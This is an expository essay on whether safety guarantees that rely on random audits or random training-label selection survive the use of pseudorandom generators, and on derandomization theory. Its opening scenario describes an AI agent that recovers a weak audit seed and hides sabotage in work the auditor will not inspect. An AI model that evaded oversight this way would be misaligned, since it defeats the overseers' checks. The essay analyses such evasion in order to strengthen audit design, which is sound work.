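# Safety guarantees that rely on randomness, and whether pseudorandomness undermines them

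## Randomness, pseudorandomness and what a predictor can know

Some safety arguments for AI systems depend on random choices. For example, a developer trains on a random sample of the system's answers, an overseer inspects a random share of its work, or a judge checks one random step of a long argument. In each case, the safety argument relies on the system being unable to predict the choice. Computers usually make such choices with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random input, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who has the seed and the procedure can compute the whole sequence. Whether the safety argument still holds when pseudorandom choices replace truly random ones depends on what the system knows and how much it can compute.

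Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 pieces of software a day for a company, and an auditor opens 50 of them and finds any sabotage they contain. If she picks the 50 uniformly at random, an agent that sabotages 20 pieces a day has about a 35 percent chance of going undetected for one day and less than a 1 percent chance of going undetected for five.

Suppose a program picks the 50 instead. If the programmer seeded it with the clock in whole seconds, a day has only 86,400 possible seeds. An agent with a copy of the program can try them all, find the one that reproduces yesterday's list, and learn what time the job runs. The generator may also be so simple that a few old lists reveal its internal state, or the seed may be in a configuration file that the agent has permission to read. In each case, the agent can predict what the auditor will inspect and put its sabotage elsewhere. She still inspects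 5 percent of the work, but she finds nothing and has no sign that anything has changed.

The agent here is a predictor, meaning any system that might anticipate the random values on which a guarantee relies.

### Seeds, tests and the next bit

A generator G takes a seed of k bits and returns a longer string of n bits. The output cannot be fully random. With a 128-bit seed, for example, G can return at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible 1,000-bit strings. If G is a good generator, no feasible test can detect this shortage.

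A distinguisher is a procedure D that reads a string and answers 1 for "random" or 0 for "not random". Its advantage against G is

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|,

where s is a random seed and u is a truly random string of n bits. A distinguisher that answers "random" on 50 percent of truly random strings and on 49 percent of generated ones has an advantage of 0.01. In the definition that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, take over from cryptography, G is a pseudorandom generator if every polynomial-time distinguisher has only negligible advantage, which means an advantage that shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every fixed c as the seed grows. Cryptographers then call the generator's output and true randomness computationally indistinguishable. A cryptographic generator has to fool every feasible adversary, including those with far more computing power than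 the generator itself uses. (Weaker generators, which may run longer than the tests they fool, serve to remove the random bits from algorithms, a practice known as derandomization.)

Min-entropy measures how hard a seed is to guess. A seed has k bits of min-entropy if the best single guess is right with probability 2^−k. A uniformly random 128-bit seed has 128 bits, while the clock seed has at most about 16.4, regardless of its length. Stretching a seed adds no min-entropy, so a million output bits from a 128-bit seed still have at most 128 bits of it. To an observer with bounded computation, though, the same output appears to have a full million bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues define a time-bounded entropy, roughly the average number of bits that the best polynomial-time model needs to encode a string, and prove that for n bits of generator output it is within a small margin of n.

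Ordinary statistical testing gives much less assurance than this definition requires. Vitányi points out in *Randomness* that statisticians have found no significant departure from randomness in the decimal digits of π, although a program of a few lines computes them. The definition requires passing every efficient test, including ones that nobody has thought of, and a battery of tests checks only the ones it contains.

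Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this broad condition holds exactly when no efficient predictor, shown the first i bits, can guess bit i + 1 noticeably better than a coin toss would. One direction of the proof is short. A predictor that is right with probability 1/2 + δ on generated bits can be turned into a distinguisher with advantage δ. The distinguisher runs the predictor and answers "generated" if the guess is right, which happens exactly half the time on truly random bits.

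The other half turns a distinguisher into a predictor. Suppose D has advantage ε on strings of n bits. A chain of strings starts with an entirely random one, and each step replaces one more random bit with a generated bit, working from the front, until the whole string comes from the generator. The probability that D outputs "generated" changes by ε over the n steps, so at least one step changes it by ε/n or more. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one bit is random or generated. To predict that bit, the predictor appends a random guess to the generated bits before it, fills the rest of the string with random bits, and runs D. It keeps the guess if D outputs "generated" and flips it otherwise, which makes it right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n. Because the advantage is divided by n, an advantage of 0.01 on a 1,000-bit string may yield a predictor that is right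 only 50.001 percent of the time. Even so, the theorem means that a generator has an efficiently detectable flaw if and only if some efficient predictor can guess one of its bits from the earlier ones better than chance.

### What the existence of generators depends on

Nobody has proved that cryptographic generators exist, but they exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm finds any input with that output, except with negligible probability. According to Levin's *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators*, Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali built the first such generators in 1982 by assuming that the function a^x mod b is one-way, and Yao then showed that any one-way permutation is enough. *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function* (Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 1999)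 extended this to any one-way function. Conversely, a cryptographic generator is itself a one-way function from seeds to outputs. If an efficient algorithm could recover seeds from the outputs, then running it and checking whether the recovered seed reproduces the string would distinguish generated strings from random ones, because almost no random string has a seed.

Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass put the condition another way, using the length of the shortest program that prints a string x within a set polynomial number of steps. As *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states their theorem, one-way functions exist if and only if computing this length is mildly hard on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of random n-bit strings, for some polynomial p. A pseudorandom string has a short, fast program (the generator together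 with its seed), and a random string almost never does. The theorem therefore ties cryptography based on one-way functions to the difficulty of detecting such programs.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) describes the existence of one-way functions as a widely held conjecture, and it remains unproved as of December 2026. If one-way functions exist, then P differs from NP, which means computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This follows because it is quick to check that f(x) = y for a given x, so if P equalled NP, it would also be quick to find such an x. P versus NP is itself open, and Lance Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026). Scott Aaronson is more hopeful, and feels "in my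 bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far (quoted in Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). Even that proof might not establish that pseudorandom generators exist, because it could show that some instances of a problem are hard while random instances stay easy, and a one-way function needs the random instances to be hard.

In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent and that the November proofs raised it to 96. The refutation matters less for pseudorandom generators than it sounds.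 Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm does not help with many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same difficulty should arise in recovering a cipher's key, since the formula needs variables for all the cipher's intermediate values as well as for the key.

The nearer risk is that someone breaks a particular design while one-way functions in general remain safe. Anyone who relies on a generator relies on one specific function that people, and now machines, have so far failed to break. In late November Anthropic published an algorithm that attacks some of the mathematical problems meant to protect data from quantum computers. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) sees no immediate threat in it but thinks the field must take it seriously.

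### Three kinds of predictor

Whether a sequence is unpredictable depends on the predictor. It helps to distinguish predictors with unlimited computation, predictors with bounded computation, and predictors without access to the source of the random values.

A generator with a short seed gives almost no protection against a predictor with unlimited computation. A predictor that knows the procedure but not the 128-bit seed can list all 2^128 seeds, about 3.4 × 10^38, and eliminate those whose output disagrees with the observed bits. If the generator is good, each observed bit eliminates about half of the wrong seeds. After 128 bits, roughly one wrong seed is left, and after 148 bits the chance that any wrong seed is left is about one in a million. The predictor can then compute every later bit. Even if the generator is bad, a predictor that always guesses the next bit produced by most of the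 remaining seeds makes at most 128 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those seeds.

Hiding the procedure as well does not help for long against an ideal universal inductor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This predictor considers every possible program and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^−L. Vitányi explains the reasoning behind such a prior. Coin tossing produces a given string of n bits with probability 2^−n, but a computer fed with random programs prints it with probability at least 2^−L if some program of length L does so. If a generator's code and seed together take 10,000 bits, then after a million output bits the odds in favour of a program over coin tossing are at least 2^990,000 to 1. If a program of length L outputs the sequence, the inductor's total surprise over the whole infinite sequence is at most L bits, so it can give the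 true next bit a probability below one half at most L times. It therefore eventually predicts any computable sequence, meaning any sequence that some program outputs in full, however long each term takes. A secret 128-bit seed only makes the program 128 bits longer. No computer can run this inductor, because it would have to know which programs never produce another bit. But it often stands in for a perfectly rational agent in theoretical work, and in such work a pseudorandom sequence is no substitute for a random one.

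Real predictors have limited computation and cannot search 2^128 seeds. Even at a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take about ten trillion years. Cryptography relies on such searches being infeasible. Levin notes that a generated string cannot be random in the classical sense, but that finding this out takes an unrealistic amount of time. Finzi and colleagues treat randomness as dependent on both the data and the observer. In their account, a strong generator's output is random to every polynomial-time observer who lacks the seed, although anyone who has the seed can easily predict it.

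Mazor and colleagues extend the point to language models, which they treat as efficient next-token predictors. If one-way functions exist, there are sources of text that an efficient program can compress perfectly, but on which every efficient next-token predictor falls short of the best possible prediction by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Training cannot close this gap as long as the model stays efficient.

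Calling a predictor "bounded" requires a figure for the bound, though. The usual theory separates polynomial time from everything slower, but Finzi and colleagues mention constructions that aim at much narrower gaps, such as functions that resist only quadratic-time attackers or only circuits of limited depth. They suggest that these narrower gaps may matter for neural networks, where a single pass has fixed depth and a written chain of reasoning adds more. A model that can't predict a generator's output in one pass may be able to when it reasons at length, and may do so easily once it can write and run a program.

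If the auditor rolls dice in a closed room, the agent's computing power doesn't help it predict the result, because it has no data to compute from. If the value has k bits of min-entropy given everything the agent knows, its best guess succeeds with probability 2^−k, whatever hardware it runs on. John von Neumann distinguished reducible randomness, which comes from features of the system that the observer has not recorded, from irreducible randomness, which he found only in quantum mechanics. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (Khrennikov, 2014) gives a short account. Dice have only reducible randomness, so a predictor with a good enough camera and enough physics could predict the roll. This seldom matters for an audit if there is no such camera in the room, and quantum sources are worth their cost mainly when someone suspects there might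 be one.

Even a weak predictor can perfectly predict the output of a strong pseudorandom generator if it has access to the seed, for example by reading it from a log file. Cryptographic security proofs for these generators don't cover this case because they assume the seed is secret.

### Randomness of a single sequence

Some theoretical settings have no seed and no probability distribution, only one infinite sequence, so randomness has to be defined for that sequence itself. Richard von Mises proposed in 1919 that a sequence of 0s and 1s is random if the share of 1s tends to a limit, and tends to the same limit in every subsequence that a gambler could select by an admissible rule, deciding each time from the earlier bits alone. He did not specify which rules are admissible, and Alonzo Church found this too inexact for mathematics, as Vitányi recounts. Abraham Wald showed that such sequences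 exist for any countable class of rules, and Church proposed using the computable ones. *Experimental indications of the violation of the Martin Löf* (Segre, 2009) describes the result as a game in which Alice fixes a sequence, Bob fixes a computable betting strategy, and the sequence is random if no strategy gives Bob an edge. This definition is still somewhat weak, because some sequences that satisfy it break the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running total of a fair coin strays from zero. Per Martin-Löf's stricter definition of 1966 requires the sequence to pass every computable test for randomness, or equivalently that no program shortens any of its opening stretches by more than a fixed number of bits. No program can therefore output a Martin-Löf random sequence. In a theory that admits only computable sequences, a sequence can be random only relative to a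 limited class of betting rules, such as all rules that run within a given time, and a slower program can output a sequence on which none of those rules makes a profit.

### Replacing random bits with generated ones

Producing random digits by arithmetic works in practice, although von Neumann wrote in 1951 that anyone who does it is "in a state of sin". One argument explains most of this success. Finzi and colleagues give it for quicksort, a sorting algorithm that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower on generated bits than on random ones, timing it would distinguish the two, and a good generator rules that out. The same reasoning applies to a safety guarantee.

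1. Write the whole arrangement as one procedure that takes a string r of random bits. It runs the AI, its surroundings and the audit, uses r wherever a random choice comes up, and ends by checking whether a failure occurred.
2. Suppose that with truly random r a failure occurs with probability d.
3. Suppose that with r from the generator it occurs with probability greater than d + e.
4. Then the procedure is itself a distinguisher. Give it a string, let it run, and answer 1 if there was a failure. Its advantage is greater than e.
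5. If no distinguisher with that running time has an advantage above e against the generator, the supposition in step 3 is false, and the failure probability is at most d + e.

The argument holds even if nobody carries out step 4, because the existence of the distinguisher would contradict what cryptographers believe about the generator. It also holds if nobody understands the AI. The standard definition allows a distinguisher to contain a fixed string of advice, however hard that string was to find, and the trained weights of a neural network can be that string.

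The argument has conditions, and a guarantee can fail at any of them.

The first condition is that the whole system, including the AI, is computationally bounded, because the distinguisher has to run all of it. If the AI could search through the seeds, the distinguisher could too, and the generator's security guarantee doesn't cover a distinguisher that powerful. The bound must cover the combined computation of the model, the tools it calls, and any copies working alongside it.

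A feasible computation must also be able to recognise the failure. The audit meets this condition because the imaginary distinguisher can open all 1,000 pieces. This takes 20 times the work of the auditor, who opens only 50 because her time is expensive, but it is still feasible.

Finally, the seed has to be secret and fresh. The distinguisher in step 4 receives the string r but not the seed. It can show the AI whatever parts of r the AI would see in reality, such as the published lists of earlier audits, so the argument still holds when the AI sees old outputs. But it can't imitate a system in which the AI sees the seed, so the argument doesn't cover that case. "Fresh" means drawn uniformly and independently of everything else in the system. If the auditor restarts her program every morning from the same seed, Tuesday's list will be the same as Monday's.

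The quantity e is small for a sound generator. If no attack is better than trying seeds one at a time, an adversary who tries 2^88 of the 2^128 seeds finds the right one with probability 2^−40, and at a billion billion seeds per second this takes about ten years. Over repeated uses, the errors at worst add up, because replacing true randomness with the generator in one use at a time raises the probability of a failure anywhere by at most e per replacement. With e = 2^−40, or about 9.1 × 10^−13, a billion independently seeded uses add at most about 0.0009 to the total failure probability. With e = 2^−20, the bound is more than 900, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For these bounds to apply, e must hold against distinguishers that run all billion uses, since the failure may depend on how the uses interact. The bounds also cover only the failure probability that the generator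 adds. If d is one in a thousand per use, a billion uses will produce about a million failures even with true randomness.

The same reasoning covers losses of different sizes. If the loss is efficiently computable and lies between 0 and B, the generator raises the expected loss by at most B times e. Very large stakes require a smaller e, which is easy to achieve with a longer seed.

The argument does not cover harms that no feasible computation can recognise. For example, the AI might design a cipher and hide a weakness in it that only an infeasible search would reveal. The procedure in step 1 could not report whether this failure occurred, so it could not use the failure to distinguish the generator from true randomness. The harm could in principle be common under the generator and rare under true randomness, even if the generator is secure. An artificial case shows that no cleverer proof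 can remove the condition that the harm be feasible to recognise. Suppose a failure is defined to occur whenever r is a string that the generator can produce. For 1,000-bit strings and a 128-bit seed, true randomness leads to this failure with probability at most 2^−872, while the generator leads to it every time, however good it is.

Some protection remains even then. Everything about the AI's behaviour that an efficient observer could measure stays the same to within e, including how often it proposes ciphers and how any feasible reviewer would rate them. The protection also covers harm that appears only after thirty years, provided that a computation within the generator's security bound could simulate those years and detect the harm. It does not cover harm that can be detected only by solving an infeasible problem, or harm that nobody can define well enough for a procedure to check. It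 is hard to say how much of what people fear from advanced AI is of the second kind, and the argument does not help answer that.

### Drawing after commitment

The auditor can rely less on all this by rolling the dice only after the agent has handed in its 1,000 pieces and can no longer change them. This is a draw after commitment, meaning that the random value is generated only after the predictor has fixed its output. When the agent must decide which pieces to sabotage, the value does not exist yet, and there is no file to read or state to reconstruct. Even an agent with unlimited computation can only guess, as long as nothing it already knows determines the roll.

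The seed itself has to come after the commitment. If a program receives its seed on Monday and prints a list on Friday, the list was already determined on Monday, so the delay doesn't hinder a predictor that has the seed or can recover it.

A poor generator can still help an agent evade checks even when the draw is made late. There are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 pieces out of 1,000, but a program with a 16-bit seed can produce at most 65,536 of them. An agent that knows the program can go through all of these selections in advance, find the positions that appear least often, and put its sabotage there. The agent gains only a little, because most positions appear close to 5 percent of the time, but it doesn't need to predict the draw. With a 128-bit seed and a cryptographic generator, a computationally bounded agent cannot feasibly find such positions.

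An audit list has to be unpredictable only until the agent commits. After that, the auditor can publish it, and a later break of the generator does not affect the completed audit, provided she never reuses the seed. An encrypted message, by contrast, may have to stay secret for decades, and an adversary can record it today and break it when better methods arrive.

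## Algorithms that do not need their random bits

The auditor needs random choices because the agent would gain by guessing them. Many other algorithms use random bits to quickly find an answer that is already fixed, so nobody gains by predicting the bits. Complexity theorists have shown that many of these algorithms can work without random bits. Some of these results are fully proved, and others rely on an assumption that most complexity theorists believe.

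One example is checking whether a complicated algebraic expression cancels to zero. Multiplying it out may produce more terms than any computer can store, but substituting random numbers is much quicker. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, if the expression is a nonzero polynomial of degree d and each variable gets a random value from a set of 3d numbers, the result is zero with probability at most 1/3. A nonzero expression therefore has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of giving zero ten times in a row. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) cite this in *VP ≠ VNP* as a problem that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time. No one has found a deterministic test that runs in polynomial time on every such expression.

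### Running every seed

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Having the right kind of pseudorandom generator is enough to show that a problem in BPP is also in P.

Suppose an algorithm uses n random bits, and replacing them with the output of a generator whose seed has c·log₂ n bits changes the probability of a "yes" answer by at most 1/10. A new algorithm can run the original once for each of the n^c seeds and return the majority answer. If the right answer is "yes", truly random bits lead to "yes" with probability at least 2/3, so at least 2/3 − 1/10 = 17/30 of the seeds do too, or about 57 percent. If the right answer is "no", at most 13/30 of the seeds lead to "yes". The majority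 is right in both cases, so the new algorithm never errs.

With n = 1,000 and c = 2, this takes a million runs, while trying every random string would take 2^1000. A millionfold slowdown is polynomial but hardly practical, so programmers who need random bits run an ordinary generator once instead. The method is valuable because it shows that the algorithm does not need random bits.

Two older results make the conclusion P = BPP plausible without any generator. Leonard Adleman observed in 1978 that for each input length one fixed string can replace the random bits. Repeating the algorithm brings its error probability below 2^−n, and since there are only 2^n inputs of length n, some string must give the right answer on all of them. The difficulty is finding that string. Clemens Lautemann's proof, which Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) set out in *Complexity and Lean*, removes the probability in another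 way. After enough repetition, the strings that lead to "yes" are either nearly all strings or a fraction of at most 2^−n. A modest number of shifted copies of this set can cover every string in the first case but not in the second, so a question about probability becomes a question about whether such shifts exist. If P equalled NP, computers could answer questions of this form quickly, so P would also equal BPP.

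### Hard problems as a source of pseudorandom bits

Most complexity theorists expect P = BPP because they think some problems are very hard. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson showed how to turn hardness into pseudorandom bits. Their construction uses a function f from ℓ bits to one bit whose output no small circuit can guess noticeably better than a coin toss. It applies f to many overlapping parts of a short seed to produce many output bits.

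A small example has nine seed bits in a 3 × 3 grid. The rows, columns and diagonals (which wrap around at the edges) form twelve lines of three cells, and any two lines share at most one cell. Applying f to each line turns nine bits into twelve. On a 64 × 64 grid, with cubic curves in place of lines, 4,096 seed bits give 64^4 outputs, or about 16.8 million. Each output depends on 64 seed bits, and any two outputs share at most three of them. Tighter arrangements shorten the seed to the logarithmic length that the method above requires.

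The proof relies on the small overlaps. Suppose some test could distinguish the output from random bits. By Yao's argument, the test yields a predictor that guesses one output bit from the earlier ones. We then fix every seed bit that the predicted bit does not use, choosing the values that make the predictor most accurate. Each earlier output bit now depends on at most three unfixed seed bits, so a table with eight entries can replace it. The predictor and its tables together form a small circuit that guesses f, which contradicts the assumption that f is hard.

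Russell Impagliazzo and Wigderson weakened the assumption in 1997. They proved that P = BPP if some problem solvable in time 2^O(ℓ) on inputs of ℓ bits requires circuits of size at least 2^(δℓ), for some fixed δ > 0 and all large ℓ. The problem need only be hard on some inputs, because the proof converts it into a function that is hard on nearly half of its inputs. A circuit handles only one input length and can have any table built into it, so the assumption is roughly that no amount of precomputation makes every exponential-time problem much easier.

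This kind of generator may run longer than the algorithm it fools. Evaluating f takes time 2^O(ℓ), which exceeds the algorithm's running time but is still polynomial in n when ℓ is a multiple of log n. This is harmless because the algorithm is fixed in advance and does not search its random bits for patterns. However, a predictor with as much time as the generator could compute the output for all n^c seeds and recognise the one in use. A cryptographic generator would resist such a predictor, but it is less useful for removing random bits. It stretches a k-bit seed only to a length polynomial in k, so producing n bits requires a seed of about n^ε bits for some fixed ε > 0, and trying every seed takes about 2^(n^ε) runs.

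The breakthroughs of autumn 2026 did not settle P versus BPP. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out 3-SAT as the hard problem f. Computational Complexity notes that problems a nondeterministic machine (one allowed to guess solutions) can solve in linear time do not need fully exponential time either, so they are ruled out too. But Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem allows f to be any problem solvable in time 2^O(ℓ), and many of those seem much harder.

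Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix requires circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Fortnow and Gasarch explain that this bound covers only circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary circuits. The bound still helps with the zero test, because Kabanets and Impagliazzo had shown that a bound of this kind yields a deterministic test for expressions of moderate degree. The new bound should therefore give a test that runs in time 2^(n^ε) for every fixed ε > 0, which is better than brute force but far from polynomial.

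For weaker classes of tests, researchers can prove the hardness instead of assuming it. In *Almost-⊕P = BP·⊕P and a Random-Oracle Proof of Toda's Theorem*, Fortnow (2026) builds a generator that stretches a seed of polynomial length to exponentially many bits and fools every polynomial of polynomial degree in arithmetic modulo 2. The proof uses a recent theorem that such polynomials cannot approximate a certain combination of majority votes.

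### Computation with little memory

Researchers have fully answered the question for algorithms with limited memory instead of limited time. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The input doesn't count toward this memory, and the machine can reread it but not change it. This is enough memory for a few counters and pointers into the input. BPL is the corresponding class for machines that also toss coins and err with probability at most 1/3. The machine can read each toss only once, so it must store the result in its memory to use it again later.

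Random bits can let a machine solve a problem with little memory. For example, to find out whether a path connects two points in a maze of n junctions, a machine can start at one point and wander at random for on the order of n³ steps, remembering only its position and the number of steps taken. In 2005, Omer Reingold found a deterministic method that uses the same small amount of memory when all passages are open in both directions. The broader question was whether every such use of random bits has a deterministic replacement.

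*BPL ⊆ L-AC1* states the question in terms of matrices. A machine with s bits of memory has 2^s possible memory states, so a matrix can list the probability of moving from any state to any other. A high power of this matrix gives the chance that the machine eventually answers "yes". Removing the randomness means approximating that power with little memory.

Nisan made the first large advance with a generator that needs no unproved assumption. It divides the output into blocks, each longer than the machine's memory. A machine with s bits of memory can carry at most s bits from one half of the random string to the other, so the generator can scramble the first half's randomness and reuse it in the second. It starts with one random block x and a random scrambling function h₁, and outputs x and h₁(x). It then applies a new random function h₂ to x and applies h₁ to the result, which adds h₂(x)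 and h₁(h₂(x)) to the output. Each further function doubles the output's length.

This approach led to deterministic simulations that run in polynomial time and use memory proportional to (log n)². Michael Saks and Shiyu Zhou reduced the memory to (log n)^(3/2), but their simulation takes more than polynomial time. William Hoza later improved the memory bound slightly. For an input of about a million bits, log₂ n is 20, (log₂ n)^(3/2) is about 89 and (log₂ n)² is 400, ignoring constant factors.

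On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that L = BPL, which means that random bits reduce the memory an algorithm needs by at most a constant factor. According to Fortnow and Gasarch, OpenAI had added a version for the proof checker Lean by October 15. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls L = BPL one of the great derandomization conjectures short of P = BPP, but adds that its truth was never in serious doubt.

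The theorem concerns what machines with very little memory can decide. It does not show that any particular pseudorandom sequence is hard to predict, so it does not by itself protect anything from a predictor with a large memory. Even a generator that fools all low-memory machines may be easy to predict with more memory. In Nisan's generator, for example, every even-numbered block is h₁ applied to the block before it. The usual choice is h₁(x) = ax + b in a finite field, so a predictor that can store the first four blocks can almost always solve for a and b, and then predict every second block.

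The equality L = BPL does not automatically provide a good generator either. *Hitting Sets Give Two-Sided Derandomization of Small Space* (Cheng and Hoza, 2022) proves an implication in the other direction, that L = BPL would follow if a machine with logarithmic memory could produce a hitting set. A hitting set is a list of strings that includes, for every small-memory machine that accepts reasonably often, at least one string that makes it accept.

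Other randomized algorithms also got deterministic replacements in 2026. In June five researchers found a fast deterministic parallel algorithm for pairing off two groups of people who will each accept only certain partners. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes this as a central derandomization problem that had been open since the 1980s. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the October release, also lists deterministic polynomial factorization over prime fields. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Until then only a randomized algorithm solved it in linear time. Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas came entirely from AI. P versus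 BPP was still open in early December.

### When someone gains by guessing

A program that tries every seed gives the same answer each time it runs, so anyone who has the program can work out its answer in advance. This is a serious problem if they can then change the right answer, but it does no harm when the program tests whether an expression is zero, because nothing the program does affects that.

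In each round of a 10,000-round game, a learner predicts 0 or 1 while an adversary sets the outcome. The learner's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number it would have made by predicting 0 every time or 1 every time, whichever gives fewer mistakes. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary that can simulate it can set the opposite outcome every round, however sophisticated the learner is. The learner then makes 10,000 mistakes. Always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 would together make 10,000 mistakes, so the better of them makes at most 5,000, and the regret is at least 5,000.

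A randomized weighted-majority learner does much better. It gives each prediction a weight of 1 at the start, multiplies the weight by e^(−η) whenever that prediction is wrong, and chooses between the two with probability proportional to weight. If the learner errs with probability p in some round, the total weight shrinks to at most e^(−ηp + η²/8) times what it was. After T rounds the total is therefore at most 2e^(−ηM + η²T/8), where M is the expected number of mistakes. It is also at least e^(−ηm), where m is the number of mistakes of the better constant prediction. Comparing the two and taking logarithms gives

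M − m ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/8.

With T = 10,000 and η ≈ 0.0235, each term on the right is about 29.4, so the expected regret is at most about 59. No learner can do much better, because if the adversary tosses a fair coin each round, every learner's expected regret is about 40.

The adversary may know the algorithm, the current weights and all earlier coin tosses, but it must not know the current toss before it sets the outcome. If it does, or if it has the seed of the generator that produces the tosses, the learner again makes 10,000 mistakes. If the generator is cryptographic and its seed is secret, the replacement argument applies, so the expected number of mistakes against an adversary with bounded computation rises by at most 10,000 times the generator's error e.

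Secrecy matters here because each prediction must be entirely 0 or entirely 1. If the learner could instead split a one-dollar stake between 0 and 1 and lose only the share on the wrong side, it could divide the stake in proportion to the weights, without using random bits. It would then lose at most about 59 dollars more than the better constant choice, even if the adversary watched everything.

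### Whether a rational agent should ever randomize

Bayesians have long argued that randomizing never beats the best deterministic choice. If option a has expected utility U(a) and an agent picks it with probability δ(a), the agent's expected utility is the sum of δ(a)U(a) over all options. This is an average, so it cannot exceed the largest U(a). Icard (2019) sets out the argument in *Why Be Random?* and quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that for every randomized method there is "a nonrandomized way that yields better results from the same data" for anyone willing to think harder.

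Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, has applied the same reasoning to algorithms. He argues that anyone who knows enough to see that noise improves a method should be able to use that knowledge to design a better method without noise.

The argument assumes that the state of the world does not depend on how the agent chooses, but in the prediction game it does. If the adversary learns that the learner will predict 1 with probability p, it picks the outcome the learner is less likely to predict, and the learner is right with probability min(p, 1 − p). This is 0 for either deterministic choice and 1/2 for a fair coin, so the coin does better than both. Icard sets cases like this aside as obvious wins for randomness. Yudkowsky also makes an exception for an intelligent adversary who might predict the choice or find the random bits written down, so neither would advise the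 auditor to use a predictable list.

The disagreement is about cases with no adversary. In *The Power of Noise* and the discussion that followed it, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt defends randomized algorithms on engineering grounds. A deterministic sorting routine may be fast on average for typical lists but very slow on a few others. Anyone who relies on that average has to know how often each kind of list will occur across the whole program. A randomized routine is fast in expectation on every list, so its author doesn't need to know which lists the rest of the program will pass to it.

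Yudkowsky replied that it makes little sense to prepare for the worst case when the environment is not trying to cause it. He also said that, unless an adversary is involved, his understanding of a program should not depend on whether a 0 in it came from a random source or was written in. He asked for a modern example in which a decent pseudorandom generator fails without an adversary. None of the derandomization results provides one, and P = BPP would mean that no yes-or-no problem needs true randomness to be solvable in polynomial time. But Steinhardt's point still holds, because the usual proof that the routine is fast on every list treats its bits as random, even if a generator supplies them.

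Icard thinks there are two good reasons to randomize. One is that an agent may run out of time to think, and the best option it has found may involve randomizing. A footballer taking a penalty has no time to model the goalkeeper, but picking a side at random guarantees an even chance of choosing the right one. Yudkowsky could accept this, since more thought might still produce a better option.

The other reason is limited memory, which applies even to an agent with unlimited computing power. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.9, each equally likely, and an agent with only two memory states must repeatedly guess which. The best deterministic agent guesses 0.99 until it sees tails and 0.9 forever after. It is right about 68 percent of the time after 100 tosses, but hardly more than half the time after 500, because by then it has almost certainly seen tails whichever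 probability is correct. An agent that also switches back to guessing 0.99 with probability about 0.03 whenever it sees heads stays right about 77 percent of the time.

A deterministic agent can do the same job with a little more memory. With eleven states, it can count the heads since the last tails, up to ten, and guess 0.99 only when the count is ten. It is right about 78 percent of the time, so Icard's example is consistent with L = BPL, which allows the deterministic machine a constant factor more memory.

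For some tasks, a constant factor is not enough. Icard describes a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different customers came in a year but cannot keep a list. A randomized method can give a rough answer with much less memory than a full list needs, but no deterministic method can do so for every possible sequence of visits. The owner picks a random function that assigns each customer a number between 0 and 1, and remembers only the smallest number so far. With 999 different customers, that number will be around 1/1,000, so its reciprocal is a rough estimate of the count. L = BPL does not contradict this, because a machine in L can reread its input, while the owner sees each visit only once. The estimate is reliable only if the visits don't depend on the function. Someone who knew the function could send a thousand customers whose numbers are all above one half, and the owner's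 estimate would be less than two.

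## Choosing at random which answers of an AI are used for training

Developers usually train an AI system on labelled examples and then deploy it. Over time the examples go out of date, and some of the patterns in them turn out to be coincidences. A developer can counter both problems by labelling some of the cases the system handles in deployment and continuing to train on those. Human labels are expensive, so she may label only one case in a hundred. The labelled cases are a reliable guide to the rest only if the system cannot predict which ones she will label.

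### Choosing after the system has answered

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes his version of this method, which he calls counterfactual oversight, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on the website Arbital. The system answers each case, and a random choice then decides whether that case is labeled and used for training. He argues that if "the randomization is unpredictable to the learner", the training cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others.

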